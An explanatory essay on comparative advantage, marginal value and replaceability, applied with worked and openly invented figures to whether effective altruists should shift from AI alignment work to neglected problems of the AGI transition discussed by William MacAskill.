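# Comparative and absolute advantage in choosing what effective altruists should work on

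## What are comparative and absolute advantage, and why would a movement care?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. It supplied many of the first people to work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Suppose these people are better at alignment than nearly anyone who might replace them. That alone doesn't mean they should keep working on it, and the reason is a two-century-old idea from economics. A group can be the best in the world at one task and still do more good at another, if other people can do the first task tolerably well and hardly anyone is doing the second.

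A person has an absolute advantage at a task if she is more productive at it than someone else. She has a comparative advantage if she can do it at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, regardless of which of them is more productive. The opportunity cost of an option is the value of the best alternative she gives up by choosing it. If a researcher spends a year on alignment, for example, the opportunity cost is what she would have achieved by spending that year on the best alternative.

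### Ricardo's wine and cloth

The standard illustration comes from *On Foreign Trade* (1817), a chapter of the English economist David Ricardo's main book. Ricardo imagined that England and Portugal could each make wine and cloth, and gave the number of workers each country would need for a year to make each good. The first two columns below show his figures, and the other two are calculated from them by division.

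| | Workers for the wine | Workers for the cloth | Opportunity cost of the wine | Opportunity cost of the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 80 | 90 | 80/90 = 0.89 of the cloth | 90/80 = 1.13 of the wine |
| England | 120 | 100 | 120/100 = 1.20 of the cloth | 100/120 = 0.83 of the wine |

Portugal needs less labour for both goods, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But the 80 Portuguese workers who make the wine could otherwise have made only 0.89 units of cloth, while the 120 English workers needed to make the same wine could have made 1.2 units. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth to make wine, and England gives up less wine to make cloth. This gives Portugal the comparative advantage in wine and England the comparative advantage in cloth, even though English workers are slower at weaving than Portuguese ones.

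If Portugal has 170 workers and England has 220, each country has just enough labour to make one lot of each good, for a total of two lots of wine and two of cloth. If all the Portuguese make wine and all the English make cloth, and the labour per lot stays the same, they produce more of both goods, 2.125 lots of wine and 2.2 of cloth. If they then swap one lot for one lot, Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 people instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the work of 100 instead of 120. Any exchange rate between 0.89 and 1.2 lots of cloth for a lot of wine leaves both countries better off.

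Historians of economics argue over what Ricardo meant by his numbers. Textbooks long treated them as the labour needed to produce one unit of each good. Morales Meoqui (2023) sets out the reading that has replaced this one, in which they are the number of workers needed to produce the particular, unspecified amounts of wine and cloth that the two countries traded. He also denies that Ricardo was stating a law of comparative advantage at all. The sums above still hold under the newer reading, because they use the traded amounts as their units, and the principle holds whether or not Ricardo meant to state it.

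### What comparative advantage is not

Many people think "comparative advantage" means the thing one is best at, and this mistake is old. In an anecdote that Morales Meoqui retells, the economist Paul Samuelson chose comparative advantage as the one proposition in the social sciences that is both true and non-trivial. As proof that it isn't trivial, he cited the thousands of intelligent people who had never grasped it.

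In a footnote, Ricardo illustrated comparative advantage with two men who can both make hats and shoes. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. For example, the weaker man might make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes in a month, and the stronger 36 hats or 40 pairs. If the stronger man makes hats and the weaker makes shoes, together they produce 36 hats and 30 pairs of shoes. If they swap, and the stronger man spends a sixth of his month on hats to keep the total at 36, they produce 33 pairs of shoes. Ricardo concluded that both gain if the stronger man makes only shoes and the weaker only hats.

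So the best hatter in town should make shoes, because his lead over the weaker man is larger in shoes. The weaker man has a comparative advantage in hats, even though he is best at nothing. The case for moving effective altruists out of alignment has the same form, with alignment in place of hats and some less crowded problem in place of shoes. It requires that other people be available to work on alignment, that their work be nearly as good, and that effective altruists have a larger lead over them in the less crowded problem. If a movement's lead over outsiders were larger in alignment than in anything else, its comparative advantage would be in alignment, and by the same reasoning its members should stay.

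Nor does the term mean whichever of her own possible jobs a person does best. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that helped to start effective altruism, makes this point with an invented worker who should do research although he is better at outreach, in *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*

A person's comparative advantage also depends on whom they are compared with. The Effective Altruism Concepts glossary entry *Comparative advantage* gives the example of a talented programmer with some ability as a manager. Her comparative advantage is in programming relative to most of the world, but it may be in management relative to the other programmers at her company. A forum post, *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, describes effective altruists who switch between such comparison groups without noticing. Someone whose friends all start new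 projects, and do it better than he does, concludes that he should do something else. But few people across the whole movement are able and willing to start projects, and he may be one of them. An alignment researcher with brilliant colleagues can make the same error and leave a field where people with her skills are still scarce.

### How effective altruists came to AI safety

The movement began in about 2011. By 2017, according to *Economic Design for Effective Altruism* (Peters 2017), more than 3,000 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and many were also choosing careers by the good they expected to do. They stood out for first asking which problems to work on. They looked for problems that were large, tractable (work on them makes progress) and neglected. Extreme poverty and the suffering of farm animals met these criteria. So did global catastrophes,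 including the risks from very powerful AI, which hardly anyone was working on at the time.

This is how a movement that sent money to malaria charities came to send people into AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment and the governance work meant to prevent AI catastrophes. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, reproduces a list of thirteen prominent figures with ties to the movement. The list includes Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, and most of the thirteen do technical safety research. An insider's list doesn't show what share of the field came from effective altruism, but it does show that the movement's people are near the top of the field. MacAskill also says that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum, and that its groups often displace effective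 altruist ones on university campuses.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. MacAskill, who wants the movement to take on a much longer list of problems, is concerned with what he calls the transition to a society that has AGI. AGI-transition problems are the problems, other than alignment, that AGI's arrival would raise. One is the concentration of power, since a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. Another is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked how humans could live ethically alongside trillions of AI beings, and admitted that, as a moral philosopher, he had no clue what a good society of that kind would look like. A third is space governance, the rules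 for who may claim and use territory and resources beyond Earth, which becomes more pressing if AGI speeds up the technology for reaching them.

### The value of one more person

All of this can be true even if AI welfare matters no more than alignment. A person's choice between them depends on marginal value, which is the good done by one more person or dollar, given what people are already spending. An extra worker can add little to solving even an enormously important problem.

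American food banks provide an unusually clear measure of the difference. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to 210 regional food banks, has them bid for truckloads using its own currency, called shares. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) found that one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. The food banks already had so much produce from other donors that another load was worth almost nothing to them, even though vegetables in general are worth far more than that price suggests.

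That price results from diminishing returns, which means that each added person or truckload achieves less than the one before. This happens because people generally take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a research group that needs an economist, a biologist and a psychologist. It hires one of each, because a second economist would add less than the first. Donations to charities also have diminishing returns. Peters cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could productively use between $78 million and $191 million in 2017. Donors who wanted to give beyond that would have done better with their second choice.

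Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. Because returns diminish, it is a rough sign that additional work has high marginal value, since the best opportunities are probably still available where few people have worked. But a problem may also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, or because the field has little absorptive capacity, which is the number of newcomers it can put to useful work given its jobs, mentors and organisations. MacAskill calls this the biggest note of caution about the problems he wants effective altruists to take up. A large field can still have a talent gap, which is a shortage of people with particular skills rather than of money or applicants. Where alignment has such a gap, the marginal value of someone with the missing skills stays high however many others apply.

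Neglectedness and comparative advantage are easy to confuse because both can be reasons to leave a crowded field. The good a person does in a year is roughly the amount of useful work she gets done multiplied by the value of one more unit of that work. Suppose a unit is worth 1 in alignment and 2 in AI welfare, because so few people work on AI welfare. A researcher who would do 10 units in alignment or 6 in AI welfare achieves 10 if she stays in alignment and 12 if she moves, even though she gets more done in alignment. Her colleague would do 10 units in alignment or 4 in AI welfare, so he achieves 10 if he stays and 8 if he moves, and he should stay. Neglectedness affects how much a unit of work is worth in each field, and comparative advantage determines who should move first given those values. The numbers here are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get.

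### Where the comparison with trade strains

Ricardo's argument about countries depended on capital seldom moving between them. Capital moved readily from Yorkshire to London, but seldom from England to Portugal. If it had moved freely, he thought, English capitalists would have done best to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal, where both took less labour. Effective altruists can move between fields, but they can't transfer their talent to one another, and an hour a gifted researcher spends on one problem is an hour not spent on the others. The example of the hatter and the shoemaker therefore fits a movement better than the example of the two countries.

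Ricardo's merchants never had to work out an opportunity cost, because they could compare prices instead. A trader who could buy cloth in England for £45 and sell it in Portugal for £50 shipped it. People trying to do good mostly lack such prices. 80,000 Hours points out that if everyone's pay matched the social value of their work, one could simply take the best-paid job, but no such market exists on any scale. Actual salaries reflect what employers want and can afford, rather than the social value of the work. MacAskill, for example, put the starting pay for technical safety research at some employers at around $1 million a year, including equity. Future AI systems may have the most to gain from research on AI welfare, but they cannot bid for it.

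The movement could try to make prices of its own, as Feeding America did. Until 2005, Feeding America gave out food by a queue that counted every pound as equal, and it would offer potatoes to the Idaho food bank when Idaho had a warehouse full of them. It then gave food banks shares to bid with, which let each one show what it was short of. But Prendergast, who helped design the system, notes that few others like it exist. Two of the conditions he credits for its success are a huge daily flow of food, so that a bidder who loses today can wait for tomorrow, and participants who keep bidding for years. Career choices fall far short of the first condition, because most people make only a handful in a lifetime.

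Exchange is also missing. Portugal can stop weaving because it can import English cloth, but a researcher who leaves alignment for AI welfare gets no alignment work in return. She has to rely on her replaceability, meaning how much of her work someone else would do if she left or had never taken the job. If others would do little of it, her move is a loss to alignment that the gain to AI welfare has to outweigh. People can trade on moral grounds in principle. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) imagines a vegetarian who gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty on condition that her friend, who cares about poverty, stops eating meat. He found surprisingly little trade of this kind in practice, and almost no mechanisms for arranging it.

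People who share a goal can help each other without getting anything in return, because one person's success also advances the other's goal. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* calls this "trade+". Two effective altruists who want both problems solved can agree to divide them, and neither owes the other anything. This depends on trust that their goals are shared, so it is much less secure with an AI company or a government, which may fund alignment for its own reasons and cut the budget when those reasons change.

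Dividing the work well also requires information that prices would otherwise provide. To find her comparative advantage, a person needs to know how good other people are at the jobs she is considering and at the jobs they would do instead. Peters thought this was hard enough to require matching systems that could assign people to jobs almost optimally after asking about only a few of the possible pairings.

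## When should a group do something other than what it is best at?

80,000 Hours imagines two people, Carlie and Dave, who are each choosing between research and outreach. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would have 1 and 4. If neither person's work changes the value of the other's, both should do outreach, because 7 + 4 = 11 is the most they can achieve together. Each can work this out without knowing anything about the other. A person's "single-player advantage" is the job she would choose if she ignored any chance to coordinate.

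Now suppose there is room for only one researcher and one outreach worker, so a second person in either job adds nothing. This is the most extreme form of diminishing returns. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they achieve 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap, they achieve 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would achieve four times as much in outreach if he had that job to himself.

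| | Research | Outreach | Impact given up by taking the research job | Outreach given up per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7/2 = 3.5 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4/1 = 4 |

80,000 Hours calls research Dave's comparative advantage, but Ricardo's method of dividing each person's outreach figure by their research figure gives the opposite answer. Carlie gives up less outreach than Dave for each unit of research, so by that method she should be the researcher. The methods disagree because England, in Ricardo's example, could put any share of its workers into cloth, whereas exactly one person has to fill the whole research job. The pair loses 5 units of impact by moving Carlie out of outreach and 3 by moving Dave, so Dave should do the research.

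The economist Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, gives the general rule that when each worker fills one post and each post takes one worker, the best assignment depends on differences in output, and ratios can mislead. He concludes that opportunity cost determines the best assignment, rather than absolute advantage or comparative advantage measured by ratios. So defining comparative advantage as a lower opportunity cost still fits Carlie and Dave, as long as it means the opportunity cost of filling the post.

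### Jobs that depend on each other

Two kinds of work are complementary if each makes the other more valuable. For example, 80,000 Hours gives new figures for a community of 30 Carlies and 30 Daves. Each person can do direct work, such as working for a charity, or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate. A Carlie produces 3 units of value in direct work or donates $4, and a Dave produces 1 unit or donates $2. Each direct worker costs $2, so if everyone does direct work, there is no money to pay them.

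If all 30 Daves earn to give, they raise $60, enough to employ the 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the Carlies earn to give instead, they raise $80. That pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, but these 40 people produce only 60 units. A Carlie can donate twice as much as a Dave but produces three times as much through direct work, so the Daves should be the donors. Ricardo's ratios give the right answer here because a group of 60 can split itself between the two kinds of work in almost any proportion.

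Ben Todd (2017), co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes such a choice in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?* In the organisation's early days, he and a colleague named Matt were both thinking of working there, and it needed both money and someone to run it. Matt could earn much more than Todd, and Todd seemed better suited to running the organisation. So Matt earned to give and became one of its largest early donors. If Todd had ignored what Matt could do, he might have done more good by earning to give. This was about as easy as such cases get, because the two knew each other, shared an aim and were weighing the same two roles.

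The answer can also depend on how the jobs combine. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours lowers Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3 and tries several formulas. One adds the square root of total research to the square root of total outreach, which gives milder diminishing returns. Dave should still do research, for a total of 3.6, compared with 3.1 if the two swap jobs and 3.2 if both do outreach. Another multiplies research by outreach, so that either is worthless without the other. Dave should again do research, because that gives 7 × 1 = 7, while swapping gives 2 × 3 = 6.

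With Dave's original outreach figure of 4, however, a swap would give 2 × 4 = 8, and Carlie should be the researcher, as Ricardo's ratios imply. Changing one person's ability by one unit therefore reverses the advice. If returns increase, so that the value is the square of research plus the square of outreach, both should again do outreach. Nobody choosing a career knows the true formula, and few know their own figures to within a unit. These models are useful for identifying which facts matter, but not for deciding where a particular person should work.

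### When the other person won't move

80,000 Hours thinks it is worth looking beyond single-player advantage only if the jobs have diminishing returns or are complementary, the community's skills are poorly matched to its needs, and other people respond at least partly to what one does.

People may need to work outside their strengths when a community's mix of talents doesn't match the roles it needs to fill. If a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff but 70 percent of its members are suited to research, some of the extra 20 percent should probably work in operations, even though they would make better researchers. A community can also lack people with a particular background. Todd reports that Greg Lewis, a doctor, thought AI might be the higher priority in general but trained in public health because few others in the movement could work on pandemics with a medical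 background.

The advice to Carlie reverses if Dave will do outreach whatever happens. There is room for only one outreach worker, so Carlie would add nothing there and should do research, which adds 2 units. Together they achieve 6 units instead of 8, but that is the best she can do given his choice.

This assumes that Dave keeps the outreach job, which isn't how hiring usually works. If Carlie applied and the employer preferred her, outreach would produce 7 units instead of 4. That gain of 3 is more than the 2 she would add in research, even if Dave then did nothing useful. So Carlie needs to know who would get the job and whether Dave would take another one.

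Whether people respond to staff shortages depends on whether they hear about them, are willing to act, and agree about what is best. 80,000 Hours judges that effective altruists respond somewhat, often after a delay. But a person can belong to several communities. Someone working on alignment belongs to the AI safety community, many of whose members aren't effective altruists, and works alongside people in the wider economy who have never heard of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours describes these communities as concentric rings, with weaker coordination in the outer rings.

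In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a recruiter for the Centre for Effective Altruism doubts that individuals should use the concept much. The recruiter describes applicants who say that they are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database, so their comparative advantage must be to stay there. These applicants overlook how much their skills are needed. A charity may need a mediocre graphic designer more than the company needs the world's best database optimiser. Applicants also rarely know who else has applied. The recruiter accepts that two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs should compare themselves, but thinks that this situation is rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps.

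That is fair advice for a lone applicant, who can apply and let the employer compare the candidates. A movement deciding which field to encourage its members to enter has no such employer, but the point about demand still applies. In *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a biologist with experience of activism should normally develop meat substitutes and leave campaigning against factory farms to a less experienced activist. But if the world had plenty of people to develop meat substitutes and too few activists, both should become activists. As when Carlie and Dave both do outreach, comparative advantage then plays no part in the choice.

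### An invented movement

The same reasoning applies to a whole movement choosing between alignment and AI welfare. Every number in this example is invented. In a year, an effective altruist produces 10 units of useful work in alignment or 8 in AI welfare. An outsider, anyone else who might do these jobs, produces 6 in alignment or 1 in AI welfare. Effective altruists therefore have an absolute advantage in both fields. People already put 10,000 units of work a year into alignment and 200 into AI welfare. If both fields had the same amount of effort, one more unit of alignment work would do five times as much good as one more unit of AI welfare work.

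Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the effort on a problem does the same amount of good. If *A* is the effort on alignment and *W* the effort on AI welfare, the total value is

V = 5 ln *A* + ln *W*

One more unit of work then adds 5/*A* in alignment and 1/*W* in AI welfare, so doubling the work in a field halves the value of an extra unit.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. A research field contains many separate problems, and some take a thousand times as much work as others. Suppose that hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and that about as many problems take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. People who solve the easiest problems first will then get roughly the same benefit from each tenfold increase in effort. The result is similar if they start with the problems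 that offer the most benefit per unit of work.

| | Alignment | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Existing effort | 10,000 | 200 |
| Value of one more unit of work | 5/10,000 = 0.0005 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
| Added by one more effective altruist | 5 × 10/10,000 = 0.005 | 8/200 = 0.04 |
| Added by one more outsider | 5 × 6/10,000 = 0.003 | 1/200 = 0.005 |

Take an effective altruist who is choosing her first job. She would get more done in alignment, and alignment has the greater weight, but she would do eight times as much good in AI welfare because so few people work on it. This difference shrinks as more people join AI welfare. If the effort on alignment stays at 10,000 units, the two options are equally good when 8/*W* = 0.005, where *W* is the effort on AI welfare. That gives *W* = 1,600, which would take 175 new people like her to reach.

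Her calculation didn't use the outsiders' figures. Suppose outsiders could produce 12 units in AI welfare instead of 1, which would give them both the absolute and the comparative advantage there. If they didn't change fields, she would still add 0.04 by working on AI welfare and 0.005 by working on alignment, so she should still choose AI welfare. When other people's choices are fixed, the argument for leaving a crowded field is about marginal value. It depends on one field being crowded and the other nearly empty, and it would be equally strong if effective altruists had no comparative advantage in the empty one.

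Comparative advantage in the strict sense matters only when others respond, because only then can people divide the work between them. With the original figures, even an outsider does more good in AI welfare at first (0.005, against 0.003 in alignment). Once 17 effective altruists have moved to AI welfare, bringing the effort there to 336 units, the next outsider would do slightly more good in alignment, but the next effective altruist would still do several times as much good in AI welfare.

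If people have to leave alignment to do AI welfare work, it matters a lot which group they come from. Producing 1,400 more units of AI welfare work would take 175 effective altruists, and alignment would lose 1,750 units. The same amount of work would take 1,400 outsiders, and alignment would lose 8,400 units. This is a comparative advantage argument in Ricardo's sense, and it depends on the figures for outsiders, who each produce 6 units of alignment work or 1 unit of AI welfare work.

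One person can reasonably treat everyone else's choices as fixed, since her own 8 or 10 units hardly change the totals, but it is dangerous for hundreds of people to do so at once. Suppose that 500 effective altruists supply half of the 10,000 units of work on alignment. They all do the calculation in the table and move to AI welfare in the same month, and nobody replaces them. Effort on AI welfare rises to 4,200 units and effort on alignment falls to 5,000. By the formula, the gain to AI welfare is ln 21 = 3.04 and the loss to alignment is 5 ln 2 = 3.47, so the world is worse off than if nobody had moved. The best outcome would have been for about 146 of them to move, for a net gain of 1.13.

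80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" to avoid this kind of mistake. A person lists the best opportunities open to the whole community, works out roughly how many people each should have, and then asks what she can do to bring the community closer to that allocation. 80,000 Hours guesses that even if everyone agreed about priorities, only about 40 percent of the community's resources should go to the most effective problem, with about 15 percent spread over neglected problems that might become top priorities later. It warns that these numbers could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. It would also help if people moved gradually, since each person could then see how many others had already moved.

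### Who fills the empty desk

When an effective altruist leaves alignment and nobody replaces her, alignment loses 10 units of work, worth 0.005. If an outsider who produces 6 units takes her job, alignment loses only 4 units, worth 0.002. Replacement makes little difference to the value of the first move, because AI welfare gains 0.04 either way, but it has more effect on how many people should move. If effort on alignment stayed near 10,000 units, moving would be worthwhile until AI welfare reached about 4,000 units with replacement, compared with 1,600 without. Allowing for the decline in alignment as people leave, about 396 of the 500 could move with replacement, compared with 146 without.

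But the net gain also depends on what the replacement would otherwise have done. If she would have done a job of little social value, that loss can be ignored. If she would have worked on AI welfare, that field loses her 1 unit, which is worth 0.005 at the start, and the net gain from the swap is 0.033. If she would have worked elsewhere in alignment, her move leaves another gap there. If she was preparing for pandemics, the loss may be larger than any value in the table.

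Todd describes this as a chain of replacements. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken, Bob is free to take another, which frees someone else, and so on. The chain ends at a job that would have stayed empty, or at the best opportunity that nobody else would have taken. 80,000 Hours therefore values Amy's choice at the value of the job, minus the value that would have been produced without her, plus whatever good the freed people do.

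In its early years 80,000 Hours encouraged people to leave out that last term, and Todd apologised for this in his talk. Effective altruists had been turning down jobs because they thought someone else would do them. Todd knew of cases in which the replacement had to leave another job that was about as important. Someone who leaves alignment because she believes her employer can replace her could make the same mistake. Her employer may well find a good replacement by hiring from a smaller alignment group, which then has to replace that person.

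She may also have no replacement. Todd said in 2017 that many charities in the movement hired anyone who was good enough and then raised the money to pay them, so each person they failed to hire meant one fewer person doing the work. An employer with a fixed number of posts and a long list of good applicants could hire someone else instead. The example can't show which of these descriptions fits alignment today, because that depends on how organizations in the field hire.

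Newcomers to the neglected field can also change the calculation. Feng distinguishes two reasons for favouring neglected problems: returns diminish as more work is done, and few people are likely to arrive later and do the same work anyway. The second reason depends on what others will do, so the 200 units in the table should be a forecast. If outsiders were about to bring AI welfare up to 1,600 units by themselves, an effective altruist who moved there would achieve little beyond starting that work sooner.

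### What would reverse the answer

AI welfare's eightfold lead comes mostly from the assumption about returns. Alignment has 50 times as much effort in the example, and under logarithmic returns this alone makes a unit of work there worth a fiftieth as much. Cotton-Barratt tried a simple model of a field with 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. People worked on all the unsolved problems at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of more work fell by a factor of only about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. He was inclined to think that this slower decline came from the model rather than from how real fields behave, since more work on a field usually turns up more questions.

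Still, if the value of one more unit fell with the square root of the effort, which gives that factor of 1.4 for each doubling, an effective altruist would do only about 13 percent more good in AI welfare than in alignment, instead of eight times as much. That difference is well within the error of any guess about how important the two problems are. *Against neglectedness*, a criticism of how 80,000 Hours compares problems, makes the related argument that the comparison leaves out how steeply returns diminish, and that even a brief look at a problem gives better evidence than knowing that it is neglected.

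There is good evidence that returns to research diminish. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that keeping computer chip density doubling at its regular pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and that research productivity has fallen sharply in many other industries. But chips were already an established industry in the 1970s, while AI welfare is a new field. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field.

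Low tractability could also reverse the answer, even if it isn't unusually low. If nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system has interests, a year of hard work on AI welfare may achieve very little. In the example, an effective altruist who would leave no replacement in alignment should stay if AI welfare work achieves less than an eighth of what the table assumes. If an outsider would replace her, she should still go even if the work achieves only a twentieth of what the table assumes. If nobody would replace her, she should also stay if alignment has more than 40 times the weight of AI welfare, rather than five times.

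A new field may have increasing returns at first, too. A comment on *A cause can be too neglected* quotes Caspar Oesterheld, who thinks many kinds of work start this way because people are still learning and larger groups can specialise. A field may also have set-up costs, and until someone has met them, a small investment achieves almost nothing. The same discussion therefore suggests judging neglectedness for an investment of the size one is prepared to make, rather than for one more person or dollar.

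Suppose the first 400 units of new work on AI welfare go to finding managers, agreeing on methods and training people. One person who moves alone achieves nothing, and alignment loses 0.005. If 50 people move without leaving replacements, setting up uses all 400 of their units, and alignment loses 0.26. If 100 people move, half of their 800 units are left for useful work, so AI welfare gains 1.10 while alignment loses 0.53. A person who can't count on others to join her should therefore stay in alignment, but she and 99 colleagues should all move if they can arrange to do it together.

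Alignment could also have increasing returns. *Against neglectedness* points to problems on which progress does little good until someone combines all the parts at the end. If alignment is like this, the 10,000 units already going in make the next ones more valuable. If a researcher left just before the parts were combined, the world could then lose far more than the 0.005 in the table, and an outsider might need years to learn enough to finish her work.

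## What is the case for moving to neglected problems of the AGI transition?

Whether members of the invented movement should leave alignment depended on how important each problem was, how much work already went into it, who would replace the people who left, and how much better effective altruists were than outsiders. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill makes a claim about each of these for the real movement. When he wrote it in October 2025, some members thought effective altruism had done its work by helping to launch AI safety and could fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill wanted it to take on the job of making the transition to a society with AGI go well.

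His argument has four premises:

1. Together, the AGI-transition problems matter at least as much as alignment and biorisk (the risk of catastrophic pandemics).
2. Few people work on them, and almost nothing exists to train more. AI safety has MATS, a research training programme, and several other fellowships.
3. Pay and status already draw people into technical safety research. Someone who campaigns in public on a neglected problem earns much less and attracts more hostility.
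4. The work rewards habits of mind that are common among effective altruists, such as moral seriousness, a strong concern for the truth and a willingness to make personal sacrifices.

He concludes that one more person working on one of these problems generally does more good than one more person in technical safety or safety-related governance.

Premise 1 is about importance, and premises 2 and 3 are about marginal value. Premise 3 is also about replaceability, because if high pay keeps bringing people into technical safety, alignment loses less when an effective altruist works on something else.

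Only premise 4 is about comparative advantage, and it is incomplete because it doesn't show that effective altruists have a larger lead over other people in the neglected problems than in alignment. MacAskill reports an argument that effective altruists are also far more valuable than other researchers within AI safety, which makes this harder to show. The case for moving therefore rests mainly on importance and marginal value. That may be enough for one person choosing a career, because she can treat other people's choices as fixed.

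MacAskill would add eleven areas to the movement's existing ones. They include AI welfare, space governance, the economic and political rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI to improve reasoning and coordination, coups carried out with AI, and the preservation of democracy. The list also includes AI character, which is how AI systems should behave, for example when a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose their influence bit by bit as they hand over work and decisions to AI. The last two are s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, and macrostrategy, which is research into what matters most for the long-term future.

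### How much the neglected problems matter

In March 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was looking for neglected challenges about as important as AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. By October he thought that the AGI-transition problems together were as big as alignment and biorisk, or bigger. A simple model of the future's value supports this claim. It comes from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by the research group where he works:

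value = S × F

S, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century, such as human extinction, that destroys nearly all of the future's value. F, for flourishing, is how good the future is on average if no such catastrophe happens, as a fraction of the best possible future.

MacAskill's example uses a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so S is 0.8, and he argues that F is 0.1 or less. If F is 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.1, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 0.8. In general, removing the risk adds (1 − S) × F and perfecting the surviving futures adds S × (1 − F), so the second gain is larger whenever S is greater than F. In a reply on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says this part of his argument therefore works for any existential risk below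 90 percent, though it gets much weaker as the risk rises.

These are the gains from solving a problem completely, and nobody knows how to bring F anywhere near 1. MacAskill accepts that work on flourishing is probably less tractable than work on survival, and says that if his argument fails, this is why. He replies that AI safety and biorisk also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on them. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's early book on the dangers of advanced AI, and thought them too speculative to have much effect. He now considers that work enormously influential. But these are successes, and they don't show how many other problems that looked hopeless in 2012 still do.

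To argue that F is low, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a model in which the future's value is the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1, so one very bad factor can ruin the result. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If such futures are likely, survival is worth less and improving what follows is even more important. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on flourishing would then probably matter more than work on survival, even if it were extremely intractable. This conclusion depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows, and that is a reason not to rely much on any particular value of F.

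Premise 1 is also about the AGI-transition problems as a group. With the logarithmic returns of the earlier example, two equally important groups of problems should get equal amounts of work if people are equally productive in both. So if the AGI-transition problems get far less work than alignment and biorisk, work on them should grow a lot overall. But a person has to choose a particular problem, and one of the eleven might deserve only a small share of the work and already get it.

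### How many people, and how soon

MacAskill suggests that about 15 percent of people in effective altruism should work mainly on areas outside the movement's traditional ones, with that share rising to 30 percent or more over time. He thinks at least half of the people in the movement should see these areas as ones they might move into within a few years. He would also devote at least 30 percent of the material in introductory courses, and perhaps half of the movement's public debate online, to these areas.

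MacAskill offers these figures as rough judgements, without a model. The 15 percent happens to match the share that 80,000 Hours once guessed should go to neglected problems that might later become top priorities. His 15 percent is a share of the whole movement, including people who work on malaria and farm animals, so it isn't an estimate of how many should leave alignment. He wants work on AI safety to continue, and much of his essay is about what newcomers should learn and do.

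His main caveat is that the neglected problems can't yet absorb many people. He therefore expects a period in which many people discuss them, a few build organisations or work out what would help, and most follow other careers until the areas are ready for them. He compares this with the state of work on AI takeover and biorisk in about 2014. One reader of the essay was more cautious and thought that, with so little mentoring and feedback available, a newcomer could easily achieve nothing or do harm by sending a young field in the wrong direction. This reader preferred that only unusually well-suited people consider the work now, and wasn't sure that even they should leave AI safety for it.

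In March 2026, MacAskill and Moorhouse described several projects in *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, including an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems and hold developers to their own published rules, and a set of benchmarks for AI systems that do macrostrategy. Such a list helps people who can found an organisation, but it is less useful to someone who needs a job, since many of the employers don't exist yet.

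MacAskill thinks there is a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI won't arrive within ten years. He plans to focus on these problems for the next five years and then reassess. He expects many effective altruists to disagree with him about where they can do the most good, and he doesn't want the whole movement to work on the AGI transition.

### If AI takeover is very likely

Some people in AI safety think AI will probably take over unless researchers prevent it. MacAskill conceded that his argument might look very weak to them, because they would see reducing that risk as essentially the only thing that matters. Toby Ord replied that this doesn't follow even if the risk is very high.

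Ord supposed a 90 percent chance of a takeover and, if people avoid one, a 90 percent chance that they waste most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10 percent. Halving both risks to 45 percent raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25 percent.

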